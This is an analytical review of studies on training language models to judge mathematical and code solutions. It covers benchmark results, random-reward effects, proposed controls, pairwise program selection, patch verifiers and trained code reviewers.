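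Training runs with the same number of steps can use different amounts of computation. Duo and colleagues prepared the judging data by sampling 16 solutions to each of 113,000 problems, about 1.8 million in total. The comparison run used 250 × 256 × 8 = 512,000 rollouts for its updates. A developer could sample far fewer solutions for 145 steps of judging, but the method as described used much more computation than ordinary training.

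#### Effects on code and other tasks

All the reinforcement learning was on mathematics, but the model also became better at programming. The table shows its results on programming and on four other tests outside mathematics: science questions (GPQA Diamond), following precise instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU-Redux) and logic puzzles (ZebraLogic).

| Benchmark | Before training | Solving only | Judging only | Judging, then solving | Mixture, then solving |
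|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 57.4 | 58.2 | 61.4 | 63.9 | 56.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 63.0 | 61.2 | 66.9 | 66.4 | 63.7 |
| IFEval | 80.6 | 79.9 | 85.9 | 86.4 | 80.4 |
| MMLU-Redux | 86.8 | 85.4 | 87.4 | 87.0 | 87.1 |
| ZebraLogic | 84.6 | 83.6 | 87.3 | 86.8 | 87.4 |
| Average | 74.5 | 73.7 | 77.8 | 78.1 | 75.0 |

Training a model to solve mathematics problems raised its LiveCodeBench score by 0.8 points, training it to judge solutions raised it by 4.0, and training it to judge and then to solve raised it by 6.5. This is unusual evidence that judging helps a model write code, because the model neither wrote nor judged any programs during reinforcement learning.

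The size of the effect is uncertain. Duo and colleagues don't state how many LiveCodeBench problems they used. If they used 131, as in Singh and colleagues' work, the 5.7-point gap between training only on solving and training on judging then solving would be seven or eight problems. That is about two standard errors if the two models' results differ on a tenth of the problems.

The other four tests make the result more credible but harder to interpret. Training on judging alone raised the scores on all four, while training on solving alone lowered them. But it isn't obvious why practice at judging mathematics should improve scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about, say, the format of its answer. Whatever caused that gain may also have contributed to the gain on code.

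The mixture did as well as staged training on mathematics but scored 7.5 points lower on LiveCodeBench and 6.0 lower on IFEval. Duo and colleagues suggest that the two tasks interfere with each other when the model practices them at the same time. But interference should also have lowered the mathematics scores, since both tasks were in mathematics. The mixed model had less practice at judging than the staged one, which could also explain why it gained less on code and instructions. That explanation doesn't fit the results on ZebraLogic and MMLU-Redux, where the mixture did slightly better than staged training.

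#### Shorter reasoning

The lengths show when the model's reasoning became shorter. Judging alone left the average response to a mathematics problem almost unchanged, at 22,400 tokens. The reduction to 14,800 happened during the 105 solving steps that followed, although solving practice without judging beforehand made responses slightly longer. (The paper's figure of a 42% reduction is the average of the percentages for the five benchmarks. The average length itself fell by 37%.)

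One example in the paper asks for the polar coordinates of the point (0, 3). The model trained only to solve problems finds the answer, converts it back to check, rules out another angle, and considers using a negative radius or degrees. The model first trained to judge computes the radius and the angle, then stops.

Duo and colleagues looked for a broader change of style in two ways. The first was perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of $T$ tokens it is

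$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\right)$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the model gives to token $t$ after reading the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, and if every token has a probability of 0.25, it is 4. They had the model from before reinforcement learning score ten outputs from each training step. The perplexity stayed roughly constant during ordinary solving practice but rose noticeably during the judging stage.

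They interpret the rise as a change in how the model reasons. However, the paper doesn't make clear whether these outputs were solutions or verdicts. If they were verdicts, the rise would show only that the model had changed how it writes critiques, which might not affect how it solves problems.

The second measurement, from the solving stage, was a count of 14 words that often mark a change of direction, including "but", "however", "actually" and "wait", in 1,000 outputs per step. Both the number of these words and their frequency fell substantially. The number would fall anyway as outputs got shorter, so the frequency is more informative. Its fall suggests that the model changed course less often in its written reasoning, though some of the words, such as "while" and "still", also have other uses.

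### Where the two studies agree and disagree

According to the studies, practice at judging alone can improve solving about as much as practice at solving does, at least in mathematics. Duo and colleagues provide the clearer evidence because they report the untrained model's scores, and both methods improved on them. Their judging run also had only 145 steps, compared with 250 for the solving run. Critique-Coder's judging-only model did less well, averaging slightly below the untrained model.

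The results differ on how much a solving stage helps after training on judging. It added 3.9 points in the experiments by Duo and colleagues, but changed scores by only −0.4 to +0.3 points in those by Chen and colleagues. The larger model used by Duo and colleagues already reasoned at great length, so it may have had more to gain from learning to drop unproductive attempts. The models used by Chen and colleagues had 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and wrote much shorter responses to begin with. But the studies also differ in the source of the candidate solutions, the training problems and the share of steps spent on judging, and no experiment has varied these one at a time.

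The two studies' results on response length also seem to conflict, possibly because they use different baselines. Chen and colleagues found that training on judging alone led to much shorter responses, but they mainly compared those models with models trained to solve problems, whose responses may have grown longer during training. The other study compared its model with the same model before judging practice and found that response length hardly changed.

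The results of both studies favor training judging and solving in separate phases over mixing them, but neither study tested a mixture like Critique-Coder's, which worked best with 20% judgment tasks. Duo and colleagues used 50% judgment tasks and followed the mixture with a solving stage. Chen and colleagues' mixed runs scored 0.9 to 3.1 points below their alternating runs, and beat solving alone only at the smallest model size. Developers training a model on code could try alternating phases with little extra work, because the programs already tested in each writing phase can serve as the candidate solutions for the next judging phase.

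## Competing explanations for the gains

Practice at judging could improve a model's code for several reasons, some of which don't involve skill at judging. The model might learn to catch its own mistakes as it writes. It might get a training signal from judging solutions to problems that are too hard for it to solve. Judging might consist mostly of solving the problem, so that practicing one is practicing the other. Or the model might benefit from almost any added variety in its training, or even from updates that carry no information. These explanations lead to different predictions, and existing results already test some of them.

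### Catching mistakes while writing

Ruan and colleagues favor the first explanation. They argue that Critique-Coder learns the habit of critique, so it reasons more thoroughly and refines its program before giving a final answer. They take its longer reasoning as confirmation.

Longer reasoning can't be the general cause, though, because responses mostly got shorter in the mathematics studies. When Duo and colleagues trained a model only to judge mathematics, its scores rose on all five tests outside mathematics, whether its responses got longer or shorter. Its average response grew on LiveCodeBench (from 20,600 to 21,300 tokens), IFEval and ZebraLogic, but shrank from 12,000 to 7,900 tokens on the science questions and halved on general knowledge.

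A more plausible version is that the model checks its work more effectively, rather than more often. Chen and colleagues cite earlier analyses that found much of the apparent checking by reasoning models had little effect on the final answer. A model that can tell when it is probably wrong could skip the pointless checks and put more effort into the useful ones. Its responses could then become longer or shorter, so response length can't be used to test this version.

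The best evidence for this explanation comes from Chen and colleagues, who planted errors in unfinished solutions and found that the model trained to judge recovered most often. Ruan and colleagues don't report a similar test for code, though it would be easy to run. A researcher could insert a bug into a half-written program, let each model continue, and count how often it repairs the bug.

Two other results fit less well with the idea that the model gets better at catching its own errors. Duo and colleagues saw fewer words such as "wait" and "but" as their model went through its solving stage, and they think it had learned to avoid bad approaches before writing them down. If so, its first choices improved, rather than its ability to catch errors. Ruan and colleagues also found that their trained model gained nothing from judging its own finished programs. They reply that the benefit comes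 during reasoning, before the program is finished. But the model saw only finished programs in the judgment tasks, so it is odd that the skill would fail on its own finished programs and still work partway through a solution.

### Learning from problems the model can't solve

GRPO learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all earn the same reward. If each of eight rollouts succeeds with probability $p$ and the reward is all or nothing, the chance that the group contains both successes and failures is

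$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

| Chance that one rollout succeeds | Groups with both outcomes |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4% |
| 2% | 15% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 70% | 94% |
| 95% | 34% |

If the model solves a problem 2% of the time, only 15% of its groups of solutions are useful. If it judges programs for that problem correctly 70% of the time, 94% of its groups of verdicts are useful.

This could matter a lot for Critique-Coder's training problems. A beta distribution fitted to Qwen3-4B's pass@1 and pass@2 suggests that all eight programs would fail on about 43% of the problems and pass on about 30%, leaving only 27% with mixed results. The same fit predicts a pass@4 of 53.5%, close to the measured 53.0%, so the estimate is probably not far off.

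But Critique-Coder rewards the fraction of tests passed, so many of the unsolved problems already provided some signal without any judgment tasks.

The 94% estimate is also optimistic, because it assumes the model is equally likely to be right about every program. If the model is instead right 95% of the time on 72% of the programs and 5% of the time on the rest, its average accuracy is still 70%, but only 34% of the groups are mixed. Mixed groups also aren't necessarily informative. A model that guesses every verdict at random gets mixed groups 99% of the time and learns nothing about code from them.

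The other three studies provide stronger evidence against this explanation, because judging still helped even though their judgment tasks mostly left out the hardest problems. V1-PairRL and the method used by Chen and colleagues create no judgment tasks when every attempt at a problem fails. Duo and colleagues chose problems with both right and wrong solutions. During training, they also filtered out problems whose attempts all got the same result, so their comparison model didn't waste updates on them either.

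Critique-Coder's gains may come partly from judgment tasks giving the model a training signal on problems it can't solve, but judging can help without that signal. Ruan and colleagues could test how much the signal contributes by training one model on judgment tasks from problems it never solves and another on judgment tasks from problems it sometimes solves.

### Solving in disguise

In mathematics, a judge can ignore the proposed solution, solve the problem itself and compare the final answers. This works in the studies by Chen and Duo because their labels depend only on the final answer.

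Suppose a model judges a proposed answer by solving the problem itself and checking whether the two answers match, and that it solves the problem correctly 40% of the time. If the proposed answer is correct, the verdict is right only when the model's own answer is right, so the judgment reward is the same as an ordinary reward for solving. If the proposed answer is wrong, the verdict is right unless the model makes the same mistake. Assuming a 20% chance that two wrong answers agree, the verdict is then right 1 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 88% of the time. If half of the proposed answers were correct, half of the judgment tasks would be ordinary solving practice, and the other half would reward almost any answer.

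The setup used by Chen and colleagues may encourage the judge to solve the problem itself. Their notation separates the reasoning from the final answer and puts only the problem and the answer in the judge's prompt. If their software does the same, the judge often has little way to check the answer except by solving the problem, which would explain why practice at judging worked about as well as practice at solving. The judge used by Duo and colleagues could check individual steps because it was given a written solution, though not the long reasoning that preceded it.

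Practice at judging raised every score outside mathematics, while practice at solving lowered most of them. This is harder to explain if judging is only a form of solving, because the two kinds of practice should then have similar side effects.

#### Judging code is less like writing it

The shortcut works poorly for code because two correct programs can look completely different. A judge that writes its own program still has to find out whether the other one behaves the same way. For example, the largest-sum program from earlier fails only when every number is negative, so a judge that knows the right algorithm can still approve it unless it thinks of such a list and traces what happens. Judging code is therefore practice in tracing programs and looking for inputs that might break them, which is useful when writing code but doesn't provide an algorithm.

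*JudgeBench* (2024) compared how often models picked the correct answer from a pair with how often they solved the same problems themselves. Overall, the two scores were close for each model. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro were slightly better as judges, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B were better as solvers. In mathematics, the models did much better as judges. In coding, every model did better as a solver, even though guessing would make a judge right half the time. These models are old, but the pattern is what one would expect if models can use their solving ability to judge much more easily in mathematics than in code.

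Imitation training also provides some evidence of a shared skill. In *Generative Verifiers* (2024), adding written checks of solutions to a model's training examples made it more likely to solve a problem at least once in several attempts. Adding correct solutions to a judge's training data also improved its judging, but adding too many made it worse. As with critique fine-tuning, the model could have learned how to solve problems from the written checks themselves.

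#### Better solvers are not always better judges

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compared how well nine versions of Qwen3-4B-Base solved problems with how well they judged answers. One version was trained only by imitation, and five were then trained with reinforcement learning on either mathematics, coding, science, instruction following or agent tasks (multi-step work with tools). The other three combined all five subjects in different ways. Each model judged its own answers, once from the final answer alone and once from the full reasoning.

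Models that solved more problems tended to be better at judging from the final answer, with a correlation of 0.63. This fits the idea that judging is really a form of solving, because a judge that sees only an answer has to work out much of the solution itself. But the better solvers tended to be worse at judging from the full reasoning, with a correlation of −0.53. The researchers conclude that training a model to solve problems can damage its ability to check reasoning step by step.

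Nine models are too few to support that conclusion. With nine, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The negative correlation also depends mainly on two models. The one trained on all five subjects at once was among the best solvers but averaged only 58.1 at judging reasoning, while the agent model was one of the weaker solvers and averaged 91.1 on the same task. Without these two, the paper's scores give a correlation of only about −0.2.

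The results on code are more consistent. All nine models were better at judging their LiveCodeBench answers when they could see the reasoning. The model trained only by imitation, for example, scored 95.7 with the reasoning and 84.4 without it. Judges evidently get information from the reasoning that they don't work out for themselves. Reinforcement learning on coding raised the score without the reasoning to 87.5 and slightly lowered the score with it, to 94.2.

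Critique-Coder's judgment tasks are closer to the version without reasoning, since they show only the program. A count of how often its judges write their own solution, trace the program or look for a failing input would be more informative than any of these correlations, but Ruan and colleagues don't report one in the main text.

### The benefit of varied practice

Judging code may help only because it differs from writing code. *To Mix or To Merge* allows a rough test, because most of its models were not rewarded for writing programs during reinforcement learning. The table shows how well they wrote code afterwards.

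| Reinforcement learning on | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (imitation only) | 55.9 | 52.0 |
| Science | 57.7 | 53.1 |
| Mathematics | 59.6 | 54.6 |
| Instruction following | 60.8 | 53.1 |
| Agent tasks | 63.0 | 54.3 |
| Coding | 65.0 | 58.9 |
| All five together | 63.2 | 56.6 |

On the v5 problems, practice at following instructions raised the score by 4.9 points and practice at agent tasks raised it by 7.0, compared with 9.1 for practice at coding. The v6 gains from science, mathematics, instruction following and agent tasks were much smaller, between 1.1 and 2.6 points. Still, a model's code can clearly improve without any practice at writing or judging programs. This makes the 4.0-point gain that Duo and colleagues got on LiveCodeBench v6 from judging mathematics less remarkable than it first seems, though it is larger than the v6 gains from those four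 subjects.

Variety in the training data explains Critique-Coder's gains less well. Training Critique-Coder on both judging and writing code worked better than training it on writing alone, but the model trained on all five subjects scored about 2 points lower than the one trained only on coding. Coding was about 22% of the five-subject data, so even with its longer run, the five-subject model probably saw only a little over half as many coding problems as the coding-only model. Variety made up for much of the missing coding practice, but not all of it.

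The effect of variety is also hard to separate from the effect of checking. Among the models without coding practice, the agent model improved most on code, and it was also the best at judging reasoning. The researchers suggest that working with tools teaches a model to keep checking the results of its actions. If so, agent tasks may improve code partly by teaching the model to check, which is also how judgment tasks are supposed to help.

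One useful control for Critique-Coder would replace the same fifth of the writing tasks with instruction-following tasks, and another would drop that fifth without replacing it. On BigCodeBench, where the evidence for Critique-Coder is strongest, training on writing tasks alone lowered the 4B model's score, so part of the benefit could come from training on fewer writing tasks.

### Qwen models and random rewards

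Critique-Coder, V1-PairRL and the mathematics studies by Chen and Duo all trained Qwen models, which can improve even when the rewards are random or incorrect. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and gave each response a reward of 1 or 0 at random, with equal probability. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Rewarding only answers that matched a wrong label raised it by 24.1 points. Llama and OLMo models gained little from such rewards, or got worse.

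A random reward carries no information about which answers are right, so the improvement has to come from something the model could already do. Shao and colleagues point to its habit of reasoning in Python code, which it can't run. The share of responses that did this rose from 65% to over 90% during training. Before training, code responses were right 60.9% of the time, against 28.0% for other responses. If those accuracies had stayed the same, going from 65% to 90% would have raised the overall score from 49.4% to 57.6%. That accounts for about 8 of the 21 points gained, so the responses must also have improved in some other way.

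The revised version of the paper explains how random rewards could strengthen such habits. With GRPO's usual clipping, a token with a probability of 0.01 soon reaches its limit of 0.012, but a token at 0.9 can't reach its limit of 1.08 because no probability can exceed 1. Clipping therefore restrains increases for unlikely tokens but not likely ones, which may favor whatever the model already tends to do.

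#### Objections and other explanations

Several researchers disagree about the cause, or about the size of the effect:

- **Memorized answers.** *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested random and inverted rewards and blamed contaminated benchmarks. According to *Checking the Checkers*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise argues that this training makes the model retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.
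- **Weak baselines.** Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat what simple prompting achieves without any training. Shao and colleagues themselves found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B was very sensitive to its prompt, and that even an irrelevant one could sometimes give it a high starting score.
- **Model strength.** Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to teach the model anything, although it does make outputs less varied. They also found gains in Llama and QwQ models. In their account, a more accurate model is more likely to improve because it produces fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce.

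In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) report a result that complicates all of these accounts. They trained two versions of OLMo-2-7B on the same responses with the same random rewards. One version was from just before a later training phase with more specialized data, and the other was from just after that phase began. When the responses came from the later version, that version gained 13.7 points on average, and the earlier one gained 2.9. The quality of the responses can't explain the difference. The problems were synthetic arithmetic, so memorized benchmark answers can't easily explain the gains either.

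Mao and colleagues also found gains from random rewards on short Python problems, so the effect isn't limited to mathematics. But the effect is erratic. When they tested twelve versions from the later training phase on arithmetic, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10 points.

#### What this means for judgment training

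Random-reward effects are a serious concern when researchers compare a trained model with an untrained one. They could explain some of the improvement that Duo and colleagues got from judging alone and the rise in LiveCodeBench scores when Ruan and colleagues trained a model only on judgment tasks.

Gains that come from GRPO training in general, whatever the reward, are less of a concern when both models in a comparison have been trained. Critique-Coder and its comparison model started from the same weights and received the same number of GRPO updates, so any such gains should have appeared in both. Critique-Coder also started from a finished reasoning model, and Shao and colleagues found that models already trained with reinforcement learning improved little with almost any reward.

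Still, the two models' updates weren't identical, and the size of a random-reward effect may depend on the prompt. Mao and colleagues trained one OLMo-2 version on questions made of random tokens. When the prompt included the instruction to solve a math problem, accuracy rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%. A prompt to judge whether a program is correct could similarly bring out useful habits, even if the model learned nothing about correctness from the rewards.

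Testing other model families would help. *Checking the Checkers* counted 46 studies that trained a model with automatic rewards, and 44 of them used a Qwen model.

### The shuffled-label test

The most informative control would keep the judgment tasks but shuffle their labels. The model would read the same problems and programs and write the same kind of assessment, but its reward would no longer depend on whether its verdict was right. If its code improved as much as with correct labels, learning to judge couldn't be the cause. If the gain disappeared, it must have depended on the correct labels, and the prompt and the variety of tasks would not be enough to explain it.

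Shuffling the labels works as a control only if they are balanced. If two thirds of them are "incorrect", shuffling leaves that proportion unchanged, and the model could still drift toward always answering "incorrect". The control would then differ from the real training in more than the accuracy of the labels. A better design would use one right and one wrong program for each problem and swap their labels half the time. The average training signal would then be 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, by the formula given earlier for wrong labels.

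Ruan, Chen, Duo and their colleagues don't report such a control in the main text of their papers. The closest substitute is training models to solve problems while corrupting the rewards, and the results of those experiments conflict. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved with random rewards, but *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B learned nothing when the rewards were inverted for half of the questions. With rewards inverted for 40% of the questions, it still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards.

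The control would take about as much compute as an existing training run and would need no new programs or tests. It would be most useful with several random seeds, because Mao and colleagues found that runs with random rewards can have very different results. In one set of eight runs from the same starting model, four reached between 59% and 77.5%, and the average gain came mostly from those four.

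## Using the trained judgment on finished code

After training, a model that has learned to judge code can write several programs for a problem, judge each one, and submit the one it rates highest. This should raise its score even if its individual programs are no better. Critique-Coder gained nothing from this, but V1-PairRL got better results by having models compare programs in pairs.

### Critique-Coder's failed self-selection

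Ruan and colleagues had their trained 4B model write ten programs for each LiveCodeBench v5 problem. They then put each program into a new prompt with the problem and sampled 64 critiques of it. They chose the program with the most "correct" verdicts and broke ties by choosing the program whose critiques had the shortest reasoning. This took 640 critiques per problem, and the score didn't improve.

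There was probably plenty of room for improvement. The beta distribution fitted earlier to Qwen3-4B's results on the training problems implies a pass@10 of about 59%, against a pass@1 of 44%. A perfect judge choosing among ten samples would therefore have gained about 15 points on those problems, and the gain on LiveCodeBench may well be similar.

Ruan and colleagues explain the failure by citing earlier findings that language models can't reliably evaluate their own final answers without the reasoning behind them or some outside signal.

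But the judgment tasks in training also showed the model only finished programs. If a finished program contains too little information to judge it by, those tasks shouldn't have taught the model much about judging either. The main difference is that the model judged another model's programs in training and its own here.

The paper doesn't report how often the model's verdicts were right before or after training. So it isn't clear whether Critique-Coder learned to judge programs at all, or learned to judge other models' programs but not its own. Measuring its accuracy on both kinds of program would have taken little extra work and would have tested the claim that better critique explains the better code.

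Suppose the model calls a right program correct 80% of the time and a wrong one 70% of the time, with errors occurring at random. With one verdict on each, it would prefer the right program 55% of the time (counting ties as half). With 64 verdicts on each, it would do so about 91% of the time. Voting should therefore have helped even if the model had only a slight ability to tell the programs apart. Its failure to help suggests that the errors were consistent, with the model repeatedly approving the same wrong programs.

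The training data may have encouraged this. If each problem came with only one candidate solution, the model could earn rewards by estimating how hard the problem was, which would not help it choose among ten programs for the same problem.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, suggest another explanation. They tested 37 models on mathematics, logic and knowledge questions, though not on code. Models benefited least from checking their own answers and most from checking answers by other families of models. The strongest reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers. Phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions but only 1–2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Critique-Coder is a Qwen3 model, so it has probably already checked its programs once and missed the bugs that remain.

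### Comparing programs in pairs

Singh and colleagues found that models choose better when they compare two programs side by side. In their baseline, the model rates each program separately from 1 to 10, and the highest-rated program wins. These ratings often bunch at the top. On one problem about assigning elements to groups, four of 16 programs were correct, but 12 received a 10. The baseline chose a program that tried every combination of group and element, which was too slow for large inputs.

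A model that finds no bug in a program has little reason to rate it below 10, and nothing in the prompt shows that a better program exists. The difference was easier to notice when the prompt showed the slow program next to one with a faster algorithm. The pairwise method chose a correct program for this problem and for another where only one of 16 programs was correct. The baseline had rated that program 8 and a wrong one 10.

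Comparing every pair of 16 programs would take 120 comparisons. Their method, V1-Infer, uses 16, 32 or 48, and organizes them like a Swiss-system chess tournament, where players meet others with similar results:

1. **Coverage.** The software first pairs the programs at random, so that each one takes part in a comparison. It then gives more comparisons to programs that have had too few, against others with similar scores.
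2. **Refinement.** It sorts the programs by score and compares neighbors that haven't met yet. It repeats this until the budget runs out, so most of the effort goes to close calls.

In each comparison, the model rates both programs from 1 to 10, and a clear win counts for more than a narrow one. The weight of a comparison is the gap between the two ratings divided by 9, the largest possible gap, with a small minimum so that ties still count. A program's score is its weighted share of wins, with a tie counting as half a win. For example, if a program wins 9 to 3 and loses 6 to 7, the two comparisons have weights of 0.67 and 0.11, so its score is 0.67 / 0.78 = 0.86, compared with an unweighted win rate of 0.5.

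With 16 programs per problem, comparing programs in pairs instead of rating them separately raised GPT-OSS-20B's score on CodeContests from 66.1% to 73.3%, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct's from 39.4% to 46.1%. More judging doesn't fully explain the advantage. When both methods had 64 model calls per problem, including those that wrote the programs, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged about 33% with separate ratings and 45% with pairs across the code benchmarks. How the pairs are chosen seems to matter less than comparing programs in pairs at all. On LiveCodeBench v6, GPT-OSS-20B scored 76.3% with the tournament and 72.5% with random pairs, a difference of five problems.

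#### What joint training adds

V1-PairRL, which was trained to judge programs in pairs, reached 53.9% on LiveCodeBench v5 when it chose programs using 32 comparisons per problem. V1-PointRL, which was trained to rate programs one at a time, reached 47.4% when it chose by separate ratings. The gaps were similar on LiveCodeBench v6 (6.8 points) and CodeContests (7.3 points). The models differed in how they chose programs as well as how they were trained, so these gaps don't measure the effect of training alone.

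Singh and colleagues also ran the tournament with the model trained only on test rewards, and V1-PairRL beat that model by 3.6 points on LiveCodeBench v5. But V1-PairRL was already 2.9 points ahead when each model wrote a single program, so the tournament added only 0.7 points more for V1-PairRL than for the model with no judgment training. On this benchmark, practice at judging pairs therefore improved the model's programs more than its ability to choose among them.

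#### What this implies about Critique-Coder

These results make the missing reasoning a less convincing explanation for Critique-Coder's failure. The clearest evidence comes from SWE-bench Lite, where Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight patches for each of 300 issues and then judged them. When judging, it saw only the issue and the patches, with no reasoning, test results or repository. Taking the first patch resolved 26.3% of the issues. Rating each patch separately raised that to 28.3%, or six more issues, and comparing patches in pairs raised it to 33.3%, or 21 more.

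Lu and colleagues' explanation doesn't fully account for the failure either. GPT-OSS-20B also reasons at length before answering, yet its score on hard LiveCodeBench v6 problems rose from 40.2% for a single program to 63.9% with the tournament.

Critique-Coder judges each program separately, so its votes could have bunched at the top in the same way. If several programs get 64 votes out of 64, the length of the critiques decides the winner. Ruan and colleagues could test this by having their model compare its ten programs in pairs. Ten programs make 45 pairs, so even judging every pair in both orders would take 90 calls instead of 640.

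### Judging changes to whole repositories

A judge has much more to read when a coding agent fixes an issue in a real codebase than when it writes a short program. Two projects from 2026 trained verifiers to judge such fixes, but gave the verifiers very different information.

*SWE-CRITIX* (Hu and Chong, October 2026) trains a verifier to judge whether a coding agent resolved an issue. The verifier reads the issue and the agent's whole trajectory, a step-by-step record of its actions, the results of its commands and its final patch. It then writes an analysis and answers yes or no. Hu and Chong trained it from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model in two stages. In the first, GPT-5.5 compared successful and failed attempts at the same issue and explained what made the difference. The verifier, seeing one attempt at a time, learned to imitate these explanations on 10,390 trajectories.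 In the second stage, GRPO trained the verifier on about ten times as many trajectories, with a reward of +1 when its verdict matched the test results and −1 otherwise.

The test set has 43,445 trajectories from issues that Hu and Chong kept out of training:

| Verifier | Accuracy | Successful attempts recognized | Failed attempts recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57% | 85% | 0.3% |
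| After imitation | 66% | 67% | 62% |
| After reinforcement learning | 78% | 85% | 64% |
| Always answering yes | 66% | 100% | 0% |

The untrained model approved almost every attempt, and most of its other errors were answers without a readable verdict. After imitation training, it learned to reject attempts but was still no more accurate than approving every one. Reinforcement learning did improve its judgment, but the final verifier still missed 36% of the failures, and 18% of the attempts it approved had failed. On R2E-Gym, one of the three sources of issues, it was right 62% of the time, while approving every attempt would have been right 68% of the time.

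A record of how the agent worked doesn't guarantee good judgment. The results may also be worse for other agents, because every record came from the same model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, running in the same agent software.

*Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, June 2026) examines the code instead of the trajectory. They built it because running a project's tests requires a separate software environment for each repository, which can be difficult to set up. The verifier receives the issue, the candidate patch and a correct reference patch. It writes two to four questions, such as where the fix should take effect or what else it might break, and copies of the model search the repository for answers with read-only commands. The verifier then computes a score between 0 and 1 from the probabilities it gives to the verdicts "correct" and "incorrect".

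For training, a stronger model, GLM-5, carried out the same procedure on patches with known test results. Zeng and colleagues kept only the examples with the right verdict, and trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to imitate them. They measured the result with AUC, the chance that a random correct patch scores higher than a random incorrect one, so guessing gives 50%. Dockerless reached 81.0% on patches for SWE-bench Verified and 72.1% on a set covering several programming languages. GPT-5.4, which also saw the reference patch, scored 75.9% and 59.5%. (These figures aren't comparable with the accuracy of SWE-Critix, which has to choose a cutoff between yes and no.)

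Searching the repository accounts for only a small part of this performance. Without any questions, Dockerless still scored 78.3% on SWE-bench Verified. And because it needs a reference patch, it can't review a fix for an issue that nobody has solved yet. Its natural use is in training, where it can replace the tests. Zeng and colleagues tried this by training a separate coding model for 50 steps with different rewards:

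| Source of the reward | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 60.6% | 47.7% | 35.3% |
| DeepSWE Verifier, an earlier trained judge | 60.6% | 47.3% | 34.1% |
| Dockerless | 62.0% | 50.0% | 35.2% |
| Running the tests | 62.4% | 51.3% | 35.7% |

Dockerless did almost as well as real tests, but real tests added only 0.4 to 3.6 points, which left little room for a difference between the two. A longer run would also give the coding model more chances to exploit the verifier's mistakes.

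### Trained code reviewers in use

Developers already use models to review code before merging it. The model comments on specific problems instead of giving a single verdict, so its errors are false alarms and missed bugs.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of its Codex coding models. It can search the whole repository and run code. They deliberately accepted more missed bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. In their formula, a comment is worth making if

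$$P(\text{correct}) \times C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{verification}} - P(\text{incorrect}) \times C_{\text{false alarm}} > 0$$

where each $C$ is a cost. Suppose that checking a comment takes 10 minutes and a false alarm costs another 5. A comment about a bug that would cost an hour is then worth making if it is at least 23% likely to be right. If the bug would cost only 10 minutes, the comment is never worth making. The ordinary judgment reward has no such costs and treats both kinds of error alike, so a good judge in training isn't automatically a good reviewer. OpenAI treats the two as separate tasks for this reason, and prefers its training checks to be oversensitive.

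Most published error rates are indirect. At OpenAI, authors change their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The other 47.3% aren't all false alarms, since an author can ignore a correct comment about a minor problem. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, from March 2026, reports that engineers mark less than 1% of findings as incorrect. Its system uses a team of agents, some of which check the others' findings, and Anthropic doesn't mention special training for the task. With the system, the share of code changes at Anthropic that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%.

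The 1% figure is probably lower than the true false alarm rate, because engineers may ignore a wrong finding. Engineers can also mistake a correct finding for a wrong one. In a talk with the same title as the OpenAI post, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz recalled several comments that seemed wrong at first and proved correct only after an hour of investigation.

Missed bugs are harder to count, and Anthropic gives no figure for them. Trębacz and colleagues tested their reviewer on known bugs from OpenAI's code, but those bugs came from an earlier model's review comments, which people had confirmed. The test excludes any bug that the earlier model overlooked, so it provides little evidence about the bugs that both models miss.

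A trained reviewer can also be much weaker on unfamiliar code. In *Introducing SWE-Check*, Feng, Ling and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small, fast bug detector. After training, it matched Claude Opus 4.6 in F1 score on tests resembling its training data, where it had trailed by 0.09. On other tests, it still trailed by 0.29, down from 0.49.

### When the same model writes and judges

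OpenAI's reviewer and its code writer are the same underlying model, as in Critique-Coder and V1-PairRL. This is convenient, but the model may be unable to detect its own mistakes, or may detect them but judge its own work too leniently.

#### Shared blind spots

If a model misunderstands how a library function works, it can write a bug and then approve it for the same reason. Training the model to write and judge code using the same weak tests can make this worse, since it may learn to approve the bugs it has learned to write.

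Lu and colleagues found signs of shared blind spots outside programming. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more of their own wrong answers, but slightly fewer wrong answers from other model families. Checking also helped less when the solver and the checker gave more similar answers.

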